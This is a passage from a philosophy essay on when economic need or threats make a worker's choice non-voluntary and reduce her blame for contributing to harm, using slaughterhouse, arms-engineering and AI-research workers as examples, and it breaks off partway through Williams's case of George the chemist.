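In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), as quoted by Hirose, Olsaretti defines an action or choice as non-voluntary, or forced, if and only if a person does it "because there is no acceptable alternative to it". Olsaretti adds that acceptability must be judged objectively, so an alternative is not unacceptable just because the person thinks it is.

The word "because" makes the definition depend on the person's motive as well as her situation. Under this definition, as Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, a worker who knows she would starve without her job still does it voluntarily if she would do it even with acceptable alternatives. Cohen disagrees, since he thinks a person can be forced to do something she wants to do anyway.

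Olsaretti's condition seems right for judging blame. Two men on the killing line may have equally poor prospects elsewhere, yet one would leave for any other tolerable job, while the other likes the work and would turn such a job down. Only the first can cite need as his reason for being there. It is hard to find out what a person would do if she had alternatives that she lacks. The best evidence is probably whether she keeps looking for other work and what she does when a vacancy comes up. Her motive can also change. Someone who took the job only because she had to may, after ten years, no longer want any other, in which case she now stays voluntarily even though she didn't start that way.

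Many people have mixed motives. Suppose a worker takes a slaughterhouse job to avoid eviction but would have taken it anyway because her sister works there. Colburn counts such choices as voluntary, since he would call a choice non-voluntary only if the lack of acceptable alternatives is the person's sole sufficient reason for it.

Colburn also shows that the definition depends on what people believe about their options. A robber points a gun at Hilda, a bank manager, and she opens the safe because she thinks he will shoot her. The gun is empty. Grace, another manager, hears about this, and when the same robber comes to her bank, she assumes the gun is empty again. She opens the safe because she dislikes her employers, but this time the gun is loaded. Hilda acts non-voluntarily, even though she could safely have refused. Grace would have died if she had refused, but she acts voluntarily because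 the danger was not her reason for opening the safe.

By the same reasoning, a worker who wrongly believes that there are no other jobs may take the slaughterhouse job non-voluntarily. If she could easily have found out about the others, Colburn would treat her ignorance as a separate failing, for which she might be culpable. Olsaretti later adopted the point about beliefs. In a version that Bornschein quotes, a choice is non-voluntary when a person makes it because the alternatives "which the chooser believes she faces are unacceptable". A mistake about what is tolerable does not have the same effect. If the arms engineer sincerely thinks that life on a slightly lower salary would be intolerable, he still acts voluntarily, because he is right about what his options are.

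### Carlos and the coca farm

Colburn also proposes that an option should count as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser or people whose welfare she treats as her own. Suppose a strong swimmer sees a baby drowning in a pond and jumps in because leaving it to drown would be morally unacceptable. If morally unacceptable alternatives made choices non-voluntary, he would not have saved the baby voluntarily, and Colburn thinks he would then deserve no praise.

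Colburn tests this restriction on the case of Carlos, who takes a farm job that exposes him to dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve. This is a standard example of a non-voluntary choice. Now suppose Carlos could instead grow coca for the drug trade in decent conditions, but refuses because he thinks it wrong. Colburn accepts that Carlos now takes the pesticide job voluntarily. If his choice were not voluntary, we could not praise him for turning down the drug trade. Colburn adds that Carlos may have other excuses, so we need not hold him responsible for ruining his own health.

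Olsaretti (2008), in a reply also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, accepts Colburn's point about beliefs but asks whether only some kinds of belief should affect voluntariness. She rejects his restriction, arguing that the moral character of a person's options should affect whether their choice is voluntary. The example of Carlos supports her. On Colburn's view, the offer of criminal work makes Carlos's farm job a voluntary choice, even though he is unwilling to do that work. It would be outrageous for the farm's owner to refuse to pay for Carlos's treatment on the ground that he could have grown coca.

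We can answer Colburn's worry about praise by separating Carlos's two decisions. He turns down the coca job voluntarily, since he could have taken it, and he deserves credit for that. He then takes the pesticide job because he has no decent alternative left, and this decision can be non-voluntary without reducing the credit he deserves for the first. Workers who have refused a job in a contested industry can therefore say both that they did the right thing and that refusing left them with no real choice about what to do next.

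### Who decides what is acceptable?

If each person set her own standard of acceptability, people with expensive tastes could escape responsibility for nearly everything. Colburn imagines a party guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink, but it would be silly to say he is forced to drink it. Olsaretti therefore wants an objective standard, and she suggests well-being. She does not fully list what well-being requires, but an option is unacceptable if it makes someone go without a basic need such as food or shelter. Widerquist (2008), in *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade*, argues that people take part in an economy voluntarily only if they have a reasonable alternative to working on other people's projects. He uses theories of need to decide what that alternative must provide.

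In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, de Jasay argues against Olsaretti that an unacceptable option is one that nobody can accept, so any job a person takes must have been acceptable. This confuses what someone does accept with what we can reasonably expect her to accept. A man who hands his wallet to a gunman has accepted the gunman's terms, but that does not make them acceptable in Olsaretti's sense.

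His other objection is harder to answer. He says that acceptability is a continuum, from very sweet options to very bitter ones, and that calling needs "basic" does not make them objective. The income that most people in a rich country regard as barely acceptable may be many times what people in a poor country would. Bryan agrees that the boundary is imprecise, whether we draw it by basic needs or by expected utility. He also reports Tom O'Shea's complaint that appealing to reasonable alternatives leaves it unclear how to judge the case of a person who could live off relatives for a while. But Bryan thinks that both standards at least give us a basis for judging, and that they will usually lead to the same judgment.

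A continuum between acceptable and unacceptable options is a bigger problem for Olsaretti's original purpose than for ours. She wanted to use voluntariness to decide whether market outcomes are just, and de Jasay objects that she needs a sharp line between the two kinds of option to do so. Blame comes in degrees, and if Ehring is right that force does too, a worker whose alternatives are grim but bearable can have a partial excuse without proving that those alternatives fall below an exact line. How much hardship she is morally required to bear to avoid harming others is a separate question, which a standard of basic needs was not designed to answer.

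Even with an agreed standard, calling a choice non-voluntary does not settle what follows from it. Bornschein points out that if non-voluntary agreements did not bind people, nobody could enforce a contract with the very poor, which would make it harder for them to borrow or start businesses. A destitute worker would not be obliged to pay her dues under a union contract she had helped to negotiate. She may want her choices to count for some purposes but not others.

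Olsaretti mainly asked whether people must bear the bad consequences of their own choices, as when a worker falls ill after taking a hazardous job. Hyams (2019), in *Risk, Responsibility, and Choice*, distinguishes having to bear such consequences from being blameworthy, which requires some wrongdoing, recklessness or negligence. He also denies that voluntariness can explain why people should bear these consequences only when they had reasonable alternatives. So a worker who shows that her choice was non-voluntary must still show that this reduces her blame for harm to other people.

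### Forced to work, or forced to work here

In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), Cohen observes that the law in a modern capitalist state gives everyone the right not to work for anyone, but that most people lack the means to use this right. This is a good reason to think that most people are forced to sell their labour to somebody. It does not show that anyone is forced to sell it to a slaughterhouse or an arms company, because the need to eat does not explain why a worker has that particular job.

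Cohen asked a narrower question in the title of a 1987 paper, *Are disadvantaged workers who take hazardous jobs forced to take hazardous jobs?* By his test of acceptability, a worker is forced to take paid work if having no job is unacceptable, but she is forced to take a hazardous job only if every safer job she could get is unacceptable too. The safer jobs must be particularly bad, not just lower paid. The same reasoning applies to jobs that endanger other people. The arms engineer has a mortgage and needs a salary, so he may well be forced to work, but he is not forced to design weapons, because he has other offers he could live on.

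Several facts about a worker decide whether she can make the stronger claim:

- How many other jobs are within reach, and how many people are applying for them? The answer depends partly on transport and on what it would cost her to move.
- Other employers must want her skills. An engineer who writes guidance software can write other software, while years on a killing line may not qualify a person for much else.
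- Debts and savings affect how low a wage she can live on and how long she can go without one.
- Children or a sick parent may prevent her from moving away or working nights. Colburn's standard counts serious harm to them as a reason why an option is unacceptable.
- Her visa may tie her to one employer. If she would have to leave the country on resigning, and could not safely or decently live where she would have to go, being forced to work and being forced to work here come to nearly the same thing.
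- She needs time to search. A person who will lose her home on Friday can't wait for a reply to an application, but after a year in the job she may have had time to send many.

Pay can be a clue to whether workers have alternatives. Economists expect unpleasant jobs to pay more than similar pleasant ones, because workers would otherwise go elsewhere, but this holds only if there are enough other jobs. If an arms company has to offer engineers more than civilian firms do, its engineers could probably find work elsewhere. If a slaughterhouse easily fills its vacancies at low wages, its recruits may have no other options, or they may not mind the work.

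A highly paid worker may still lack alternatives. Most AI researchers who could get well-paid work elsewhere are not forced to stay at a company they think is dangerous. But if a researcher's visa depends on her job and she would face persecution in her home country, her salary does not give her an acceptable alternative. She would need another employer who could sponsor her visa, and she would not know whether she was forced to stay until she had looked for one.

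A slaughterhouse worker's claim that she is forced to do her job can be true at first and later become false. Suppose she has two children and three weeks' savings, and has applied unsuccessfully to a supermarket and a care home. When she accepts a job on the killing line, she is forced both to work and to take that job in particular. Six months later, the care home offers her a job with slightly lower pay and hours that fit around school. If she turns it down, she can still say she is forced to work, but no longer that she is forced to work at the slaughterhouse.

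If a slaughterhouse worker's only other possible employer is a tobacco factory, she is forced to work in one contested industry or the other, but not in either one in particular. Critics who think making cigarettes is just as wrong as killing animals can't reasonably blame her for failing to switch, though those who think it much less wrong can ask why she didn't apply to the factory.

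## Why should being forced reduce blame?

Suppose the police threaten to beat a prisoner and he confesses. A court may refuse to hear the confession because the police coerced it. His accomplices, who are in trouble because he confessed, may think that he behaved badly and ought to have taken the beating. Harry Frankfurt opens *Coercion and moral responsibility* (1988, first published in 1973) with this example, and he allows that the accomplices may be right. They can accept everything the court believes about the threat, since they are judging whether he wronged them and not whether the confession can be used in court.

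Critics can agree that a worker had no acceptable alternative and still blame her. If pressure sometimes reduces blame, there must be a reason, and which workers are less to blame depends on what that reason is.

### Having no alternative is not enough

One simple suggestion is that people under threat escape blame because they could not have done anything else. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, tested it on a man called Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something. Before he does it, someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. Frankfurt describes three versions of Jones:

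- One always carries out his decisions, whatever the cost. The threat has no effect on him, and he is as responsible as if nobody had made it.
- Another panics, forgets what he had decided and acts from terror alone. He is not responsible for the act, though he may be to blame for having decided on it earlier.
- The last takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but in fact he acts on his original decision. Frankfurt holds him fully responsible.

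A critic might reply that the last Jones could still have defied the threat. Frankfurt therefore adds a man called Black, who can tell what Jones is about to decide and will intervene only if Jones is going to decide against Black's wishes. Black might use a threat, a potion or direct interference with Jones's brain. Jones decides as Black wishes, so Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but this played no part in what he did, so it would be unreasonable to excuse him because of it.

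By this reasoning, a man in the fraud compound who would happily run the same swindles for a commission can't use the guards as his excuse. The pressure has to be the reason he acts, much as Olsaretti's definition of voluntary choice requires. This condition limits when the excuse is available, but it doesn't explain why fear of a beating should excuse anyone, when the AI researcher can say just as truly that her salary is the reason she acts.

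### A will that gives way

Frankfurt's later essay offers an explanation based on a distinction between duress and coercion, which *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a university teaching handout, sets out. Someone who hands over his wallet because that seems more sensible than taking a beating acts under duress. The decision is unpleasant, but it is his own and he remains responsible for it. Coercion in Frankfurt's strict sense occurs only when the threat arouses a desire that the victim cannot control and does not want to act on. His example is a man with a pathological terror of bees who does what he is told to avoid a sting, even though he may recognise that accepting the sting would be more reasonable. He is not responsible, because the fear would have moved him whatever he thought of it.

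This explains the bee case well, but most people who give in to threats, including the captive, still weigh their options and choose. *Rationale of the Defense (as an Excuse)*, a section of a criminal law textbook, observes that a coercive threat creates an intention rather than negating it. Frankfurt can accept this and conclude that the captive acts under duress and is still responsible. Calm victims therefore don't refute his theory, but they do show that it excuses very few people.

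It also seems to miss some people who deserve an excuse. In *Culpability, Duress and Excuses* (2014), a symposium with Marcia Baron, Gideon Rosen discusses the real case of a soldier who was forced at gunpoint to take part in a massacre of civilian prisoners. Joining in was not clearly justified, and he had not clearly lost the capacity to choose, yet Rosen finds it plausible that he is not to blame. If only incapacity could excuse him, a soldier who panicked would be excused, while one who understood his position and saw no other way to survive would be culpable. That is hard to believe, since both face the same threat and have the same reason to obey.

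A milder version of the view requires only that fear disturb a person's reasoning. The legal philosopher Antony Duff adds that the fear must be enough to unsettle even a sober person of reasonable firmness. This excludes people who panic at a trivial threat, but the view still gives no reason to blame coerced people less if their reasoning works normally. The view is particularly hard to apply to a job, because it isn't plausible that fear disturbed the slaughterhouse worker's reasoning throughout her application, her interview and the several hundred shifts she has worked since.

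### The lesser evil

Agule's *Distinctive Duress* gives the example of a father who speeds to hospital with an injured child. He can argue that the risk to other road users was a smaller evil than leaving the child untreated. The lesser-evil test applies the same reasoning to threats. Giving in is permissible if it does less harm than holding out, so a person may injure somebody to avoid being killed, but may not kill somebody to avoid an injury. Neither justification requires a loss of self-control, so a calm, deliberate person can claim it as easily as a frightened one.

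Comparing harms is not enough, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody may take one person's spare kidney by force to save another's life, although dying is worse than losing a kidney. We could add conditions to the test to exclude such cases, but according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that any widely accepted principle would then cover all the others. An obvious condition would forbid harming an uninvolved person to escape harm oneself. The captive does this when he avoids a beating by taking the savings of people who had nothing to do with it. But a total ban would go too far, because it would also rule out damaging a car to save an arm, as in Kiener's example. Taking a stranger's life savings seems harder to justify than damaging her car but easier to justify than taking her kidney.

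Some of the people we are most reluctant to blame also fail the test. In *Individual Responsibility under Systemic Corruption*, Ceva and Bagnoli (2021) describe Mary, who is leaving a newspaper office with her infant daughter when she meets a group of gunmen. They will kill the child unless Mary lets them into the building. She does, knowing that they will probably murder some of her colleagues. If we count only lives, she chose the greater evil. Ceva and Bagnoli deny that her act was permissible, since every option she had involved serious wrong, but they think compassion is a better response to her than blame.

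We might say that a mother may give her own child's life extra weight. Agule considers a less dramatic case, in which Abra lives with her children in a peaceful country with few economic opportunities. She could wait in a long queue for visas to a richer country. Instead, after weeks of deliberation, she submits fraudulent papers to jump the queue, and her children get a much better life. Agule accepts that Abra may give her children's interests more weight than other people's. But unless she may give them infinitely more weight, they can still be outweighed by the interests of the families she has pushed back, whose children need the visas just as much. A slaughterhouse worker with children to feed has a stronger reason than Abra, but that reason can also be outweighed by the interests of others.

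A person's reasonable beliefs also matter, because threats can be empty and job markets hard to judge. Baron argues in *Culpability, Excuse, and the 'Ill Will' Condition* that a justification requires a reasonable belief, but the belief need not be true. If she is right, a captive who reasonably expected a beating keeps any justification he had, even if the guards were bluffing.

### A fair opportunity to refuse

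The soldier in Rosen's case did wrong and could still think clearly, so any excuse for him must rest on something else. Philosophers such as David Brink and Dana Nelkin appeal to fair opportunity. On their account, which Agule summarises, people are responsible for a wrong if they can recognise and respond to moral reasons and also have a fair opportunity to use that ability. A threat can deny someone that opportunity without impairing the ability. R. Jay Wallace has a related view, on which we may hold people responsible only for what we could reasonably have expected of them.

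This moves the question from what the soldier could do to what other people could fairly have demanded of him. He could have refused and died, and perhaps the bravest person in his unit would have. But blaming him for not doing so treats an exceptional act as the ordinary standard. In Agule's summary, Rosen says that we require only basic moral decency from one another, not a perfect commitment to morality. Someone can meet that requirement and still do wrong under enough pressure.

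The view's weakness is that "fair" and "reasonable" can just restate the verdict. If two people disagree about whether the slaughterhouse worker could reasonably be expected to refuse the job, the view gives them no way to decide who is right. It does narrow their dispute to how much hardship refusing would have caused her and what other people bear in similar situations, rather than how strongly she felt. How much hardship is enough to reduce blame is a separate question, and no single answer fits every kind of harm.

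Agule thinks that even this account is incomplete, since Abra had plenty of time, a clear head and a tolerable life if she waited. He begins with the fact that people have limited attention. A good parent notices her own children's needs quickly and feels them strongly, and we would not want her to be otherwise. But the same disposition will sometimes lead her to neglect other people's interests, and then she will do wrong because she is a good parent. Agule argues that she deserves a new kind of defence, which he calls distinctive duress. It resembles a justification because her act comes from a good moral character, and it resembles an excuse because we can't reasonably expect someone with that character to give those interests proper weight.

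He has another reason not to simply excuse her. An ordinary excuse suggests that something went wrong with her as an agent, and a mother may find it insulting to hear that what she did for her children was not fully her own act. Many workers would feel the same way, since a man who says he kept a bad job for his family is usually proud of it.

Still, Agule's defence seems too generous. An official who gives his nephew a contract may also have overlooked the other bidders out of affection, so the defence would seem to excuse him too. And people can later notice what they overlooked at first. The slaughterhouse worker may have thought only of the rent when she took the job, but she now sees the animals every day.

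### Harder choices and worse motives

All of these accounts set a threshold above which a person is responsible and below which she is not. Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, argues that how much blame a person above the threshold deserves depends partly on how difficult it would have been to do the right thing and how much she would have had to sacrifice. Suppose two clerks keep quiet about a firm's dangerous product. If they had spoken up, the first would have faced only brief awkwardness with colleagues, while the second would have lost her livelihood. Both may be to blame, but the first is more to blame.

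The view that difficulty reduces blame suits economic need well, because it gives the slaughterhouse worker a partial excuse without requiring her to show that she was helpless or that nobody could have expected her to refuse. But not every difficulty should count. If a miser keeps borrowed money because he finds it agonising to repay, we do not blame him less than a generous man who keeps borrowed money, because the miser's agony comes from the fault we are blaming him for. Difficulty reduces blame more convincingly when it comes from a person's situation than from her vices.

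Another approach, taken by quality-of-will theories, is to blame people for the ill will or indifference towards others that their acts express. Erin Kelly's *What is an excuse* (2018) similarly describes blame as pointing to a person's moral unreliability and tracing it to something lasting in her character. Taking a harmful job to avoid eviction is weaker evidence of such a defect than taking it for a bonus. A person who harms others for a small luxury evidently doesn't care much about them, but one who does so only under severe pressure may care a good deal.

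Baron questions whether blame requires ill will. A careless driver may wish everyone well and still deserve blame for running somebody over. People who act from need can also feel contempt for those they harm. One captive may be deeply ashamed of cheating widows, while another, equally afraid of the guards, thinks the widows are fools who deserve it. The same beating may partly excuse what both men do, but if attitudes matter to blame, the second man deserves more of it.

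### The puzzle of temptation

Suppose that the AI company pays its researcher $5 million a year, and that the money influences her as strongly as the fear of eviction influences the slaughterhouse worker. Hardly anyone thinks she has an equally good excuse, though she should if pressure on the will is what excuses people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty for accounts like Joel Feinberg's, which measure coercion by how much pressure a person feels. People have done terrible things for fame, wealth and love, and the strength of the attraction does not seem to excuse them.

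Frankfurt accepts part of the conclusion that others find absurd, because he thinks that offers can coerce. He imagines a man who wants fame but does not want to be moved by that desire, and who cannot turn down an offer that would make him famous. By the same reasoning, a researcher who is content with wanting $5 million is responsible for taking it, even if she could not have resisted, while one who despises her love of money and can't overcome it has been coerced. The position is consistent, but it makes her excuse depend on whether she disapproves of her own desire for money. Few salaries are irresistible in this sense, since most people who accept one would manage to refuse it if they expected the job to land them in prison.

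The lesser-evil test does not excuse the researcher in the ordinary case, because if she refuses, she goes on living as she did before and has no evil to avoid. By contrast, the mother in Feinberg's story of the millionaire, whose child needs expensive treatment, would avoid a death by accepting his offer. The need for money can excuse someone when going without it would be a disaster, and the test gives the same result whether the person faces a threat or an offer.

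The fair opportunity view leads to a similar answer and applies to more cases. On this view, a person's opportunity to do right depends on what refusing would leave her with, not on how strongly she wanted to accept. The researcher who turns down $5 million still has a home, a profession and other employers, and so has a better opportunity to do right than most people ever get. The engineer who might lose his house if he took a lower salary has a somewhat worse opportunity, though a far better one than the captive's.

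Nelkin's account has more trouble, since giving up $5 million is a sacrifice that plenty of decent people would find difficult. One response is to count only sacrifices that leave a person badly off. Another is to accept that a huge salary reduces blame a little. If two researchers join a company that each believes may cause a catastrophe, one for $5 million a year and the other for an extra $500, the second appears to care less about the catastrophe, because so little was enough to outweigh it. On a quality-of-will theory, then, a huge salary may make one greedy person slightly less blameworthy than another, though both are more blameworthy than someone who acted to keep her children housed.

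### Does the coercer's guilt reduce the victim's?

Carla Bagnoli thinks the captive remains responsible for his frauds despite the threat, although he might argue that the blame belongs to the gang. *Claiming Responsibility for Action Under Duress* (Bagnoli 2018) contrasts threats with physical force. A bouncer who can carry a customer out of a bar does not need her cooperation, so if she walks out when he threatens to remove her, her choice makes no difference to the result. But no guard can make the captive write a persuasive letter by moving his fingers. The gang has to get him to consider the threat and decide what to do. In Bagnoli's view, the gang wrongs him by exploiting his power to deliberate, and he remains responsible for what he decides because he used that power.

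He may be responsible in this sense without being blameworthy. Ceva and Bagnoli hold that Mary is responsible for letting the gunmen in and that it is appropriate for her to feel guilty, but they do not think others should blame her. They contrast her with Professor Desert, who sits on a research grants committee. The chair wants to reward an ally, Professor Golucky, for a past favour, although his proposal only rehashes old work. Colleagues hint to Desert that she will lose her seat if she does not support him. She has devoted her life to her career, so she votes for Golucky, and a talented young researcher loses his funding. Ceva and Bagnoli judge that Desert is both responsible and blameworthy.

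They explain the difference mainly by her office. The research council gave Desert her vote so that she would promote good research, and she uses it to protect her status. But if the callers had threatened to kill her, she would still be casting an official vote to protect herself, and few people would blame her. So the size of the threatened loss must matter too. The explanation is also hard to apply to private industry, because an arms engineer who designs an effective missile is using his position exactly as his employer intends.

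If the gang and the captive are both responsible, they do not divide a fixed amount of blame between them, so the captive does not deserve less just because the gang deserves more. Two people who plan a murder together do not each deserve half as much blame as someone who plans one alone. Bagnoli similarly argues that holding the victim of a threat responsible does not lessen the coercer's wrong. The gang's beatings make the gang guilty and may also excuse the captive, but he would not become more culpable if his guards turned out to be acting under threat themselves.

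Frankfurt's example of two avalanches supports this. A man reaches a fork in the road. In one version, someone on the hillside will start an avalanche if he goes left, and in the other he can see that going left will set one off naturally. Both times he goes right because he wants to live, and Frankfurt sees no reason to call him freer in one case than the other. If the right-hand path also takes him through a farmer's crops, he has the same excuse for walking through them in both versions. If that excuse worked by passing the blame to someone else, he would have no excuse in the natural case, because there would be nobody else to blame.

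Hetherington's dissertation, also called *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1999), gives the coercer a larger role. On this account, a victim who permissibly complies is carrying out the coercer's plan for her, so she lacks the independence that responsibility requires. Her decision to comply still needs a justification, and she has one only if refusing would immediately and permanently end her ability to live as an autonomous being. A credible threat of death meets this condition, but most threats of a beating probably do not. A slaughterhouse worker also carries out her employer's plans, but losing her wages would not meet this condition either.

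### When nobody makes a threat

Except for Hetherington's, none of these explanations strictly requires someone to make a threat. Ceva and Bagnoli note that even when nobody in a corrupt institution makes an explicit threat, the consequences of standing out can be so severe that people no longer treat it as an option. Bagnoli (2023) adds in *Responsibility and Coercion* that coercion can build on economic structures that narrow people's sense of what they could do. A worker in a town with one large employer may be in this position even if nobody has threatened her.

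The incapacity explanation applies in principle to a worker in economic need, since for Frankfurt it does not matter where an irresistible desire comes from. But it will rarely reduce her blame, because poverty usually puts pressure on people for months and leaves them able to think, even when they are tired and worried. The explanation fits a starving man who grabs a loaf better than an employee who works regular shifts.

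The lesser-evil argument applies to economic need as fully as it does to threats, because losing a home is just as bad whether a gang burns it down or a landlord repossesses it. But it justifies a worker's choice only if her contribution is a lesser evil than the hardship she avoids, and we have granted for the sake of argument that the work contributes to a serious wrong. The kidney case also applies to need as much as to threats. At best, the lesser-evil argument will justify small contributions made to avoid severe hardship, so it helps a cleaner at the arms factory who would otherwise go hungry more than it helps the engineer.

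There seems to be one reason to excuse people under natural pressure more readily than people under threat. If we readily excuse those who give in to threats, threats become more useful to the people who make them, whereas excusing someone who acts to escape an avalanche does not make avalanches more likely. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen similarly thought that the criminal law should be clearest when the temptation to commit a crime is strongest. Poverty falls between the two cases. It is not an agent, but a company that needs people for ugly work can choose to open its plant where they are desperate. This may be a reason to be careful about which excuses we announce in advance. It is not evidence about what a particular worker deserves, since she is no more culpable just because blaming her would discourage her employer.

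The explanations based on difficulty and quality of will apply to economic need more easily than the others. Neither requires a threat, an emergency or a collapse of self-control, and both allow for degrees. If the slaughterhouse worker would face serious hardship by refusing the work, and would leave for any decent job, refusing is hard for her and her motive shows no contempt for anyone. She deserves less blame than a colleague with savings who does the same work for the overtime, though these facts alone do not remove all blame.

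If the work is wrong and the slaughterhouse worker chose it with a clear head, only the lack of a fair opportunity to refuse it could clear her completely. In this respect, poverty differs from a gunman's threat in how much time it leaves her to decide. A bank teller held at gunpoint has a few seconds to make one decision, whereas the slaughterhouse worker can reconsider every week, and other people can fairly expect more of her as her options improve. Her opportunity also depends on what other people provide. If the town pays a decent unemployment benefit, she can refuse the job without losing her home, and she is more to blame for taking it than in a town that pays nothing.

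## How much hardship must a worker accept to avoid taking part in harm?

A man fleeing someone who wants to stab him can escape only through your garden, and he tramples your flowers. Corvino (2020), in *Sweatshops, Harm and Exploitation*, points out that the man had an alternative, letting his attacker catch him, but that it would have harmed him far more than losing the flowers harmed you. Even if he faced the same danger, he would have less of a defence if his escape destroyed everything you own and he could never repay you, and less still if it left you unable to walk. Corvino adds that how likely the escape was to save him also matters, and that he owes you for the flowers even if he is not to blame.

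A worker must accept more hardship to avoid taking part in a harm when the harm is graver or more likely, and when her part in it would be larger or more direct. So the threat of eviction gives a cleaner at an arms factory a better defence than it gives an engineer there.

*Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), by the philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, distinguishes between two costs of doing something. The *required cost* is the most a person can be morally required to give up to do it, and the *necessary cost* is what she would actually have to give up. If the necessary cost is higher than the required cost, she has no responsibility to do it. Suppose a slaughterhouse worker can be morally required to give up as much as a fifth of her income to avoid the work. She must then accept a care home job that pays a tenth less, but she may stay where she is if the only other job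 would halve her income.

In that second case she does nothing wrong by staying. We have granted that her industry commits a serious wrong, but it does not follow that everyone who contributes to it acts wrongly. If leaving would bring less hardship than she is required to accept, staying is wrong, but the difficulty of leaving can still reduce her blame, as it did for the clerk who would have lost her livelihood by speaking up.

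Likelihood matters most for the AI researcher, whose company may never cause the disaster she fears. Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty* holds that people can be responsible for contributions that no one could prove beyond reasonable doubt. Barry thinks that rich people who are unsure whether they contribute to poverty should err towards compensating too much, because too little would be the worse mistake. By similar reasoning, the researcher can't ignore a risk just because it is small. A one in a hundred chance of killing a million people has the same expected toll as killing ten thousand for certain. She is responsible for only part of that risk, but even that part can outweigh a good deal of inconvenience.

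### Doing, enabling and allowing

Barry and Øverland's distinction between doing, enabling and allowing harm was developed to explain what rich people owe to the poor, but it also applies to work. Someone *does* harm if an unbroken causal process leads from her act to the injury, as when she pushes a boulder down a hill onto a man. She *enables* harm if she supplies the means or removes an obstacle that would have prevented it, for example by driving away a parked car that would have stopped the boulder. She *allows* harm if she merely fails to prevent it. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry 2019), selling arms to a regime that terrorises its people is a particularly serious example of enabling.

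People who do or enable harm usually owe more than those who allow it, because they "give rise to cost". The victim would have been fine if they had not been there, whereas the absence of a bystander who failed to help would not have spared him.

The engineer enables harm by designing the means to cause it, while the captive harms people directly by writing the messages used to take their savings. The slaughterhouse worker on the killing line also does harm directly, if killing animals wrongs them. The workers with the fewest options are therefore often the ones who harm directly, so a principle that requires more of people who do so will require a lot of these workers. However, a direct contribution can be small. The slaughterhouse might kill almost as many animals without her, while one improvement to a guidance system could affect thousands of people.

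Barry and Øverland (2011), in *How Much for the Child?*, argue that a bystander who has no part in the harm must ordinarily make a moderate sacrifice to save a child's life, but no more. They think she should probably give up a finger but need not give up a leg. In one of their examples, Bob is banking online when he overhears his neighbours discussing their dying son. He could pay for the boy's treatment with one click, but it would take most of his retirement savings. They think he is allowed to refuse. In another version, Bob could turn an avalanche away from a child, but only towards the new house in which he has invested most of his savings. They think he need not do this either, if nobody will repay him.

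These cases suggest that if a bystander must accept a moderate loss to save a life, a worker such as an engineer must accept at least that much to avoid helping to take one. Barry and Øverland give no exact figure for how much more a contributor must sacrifice, but Barry says that someone who negligently knocks a person into a pool must make very large sacrifices, if necessary, to stop him drowning.

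The comparison with rescue works only if refusing to take part would prevent some harm. Unlike Bob's click, which would save the boy, a worker's resignation may save nobody. For now, we can assume that resigning would prevent some harm.

### A scale of hardship

A worker who packs meat at the slaughterhouse makes a small contribution to what we are assuming is a serious wrong. The table applies four of the main views to her case. It shows whether refusing the job would be an acceptable alternative by the standard of basic needs, whether the job would be the lesser evil, whether she had a fair opportunity to refuse, and how much the difficulty of refusing would reduce her blame.

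| What refusing would cost her | Acceptable alternative? | Is the job the lesser evil? | Fair opportunity to refuse? | Reduction for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger or homelessness | No | Probably | No | Large |
| Her child's medical care | No, if the illness is serious | Probably, if the illness is serious | No | Large |
| Her home, though she can rent elsewhere | Usually | Doubtful | Reduced | Substantial |
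| Debt that she can repay slowly | Yes | No | Somewhat reduced | Moderate |
| A large pay cut that leaves her comfortable | Yes | No | Yes | Slight |
| Status | Yes | No | Yes | Slight, if any |

The views largely agree about the top two rows. If refusing would leave her hungry or on the street, she may pack meat, and anyone who thinks she may not should still excuse her. The same is true if she needs the wage to pay for a child's insulin, but not if she needs it for cosmetic dental work. This verdict depends on her part in the harm being small. If the only job in town were filling shells with nerve gas for use on a village, hunger would not make it permissible to take the job, though it might reduce her blame.

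Losing a home is the hardest case, partly because it can mean different losses. A family that moves from a house to a rented flat has lost money, and perhaps a garden and a school. A family with nowhere to go belongs in the top row. Barry and Øverland's avalanche case suggests that a house is more than a moderate loss, even when a child's life is at stake. But Bob, the homeowner in that case, had no part in causing the avalanche. If an engineer's work makes a weapon much deadlier and he knows its buyers will use it on civilians, he may have to give up a house that Bob could have kept.

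Financial help from others matters here too, as it did with unemployment benefit. Barry and Øverland think whether Bob must sacrifice his house seems to depend on whether others would compensate him. An engineer whose union would cover his mortgage for a year while he looked for other work likewise has much less of an excuse for staying.

The hardship a debt causes depends on what will happen to the worker if she doesn't pay, since she could owe anything from a student loan to money borrowed from a violent lender. Whether the debt counts for less if she borrowed freely is a question about prior fault. The hardship of a pay cut depends on what she has left. A researcher who loses 40 per cent of a $300,000 salary still has $180,000, whereas a packer who loses 40 per cent of $25,000 is left with $15,000 and may no longer be able to pay her rent.

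Losing status is a real loss, and some people would rather lose a house than a career they are proud of. But how hard a person finds a loss is a poor measure of its size; a miser, for example, may find it agonising to repay a loan. Barry makes the same objection to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's suggestion that duties to help should depend on psychological difficulty. He adds that, on this view, a generous woman would have to give away nearly everything because she minds giving so little.

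Barry therefore wants a more objective measure but doesn't supply one. Laura Valentini objected that examples alone can't show how to measure hardship, and Barry concedes that this leaves the principle underspecified. The scale has the same weakness. We can use it to rank hunger as worse than a pay cut, but not to work out exactly how many years of debt are as bad as losing a home.

### George the chemist

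In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) described a man whose need falls somewhere in the middle of this scale. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health limits what he can do. His wife works to support the family, they struggle to find care for their small children, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons.

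George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

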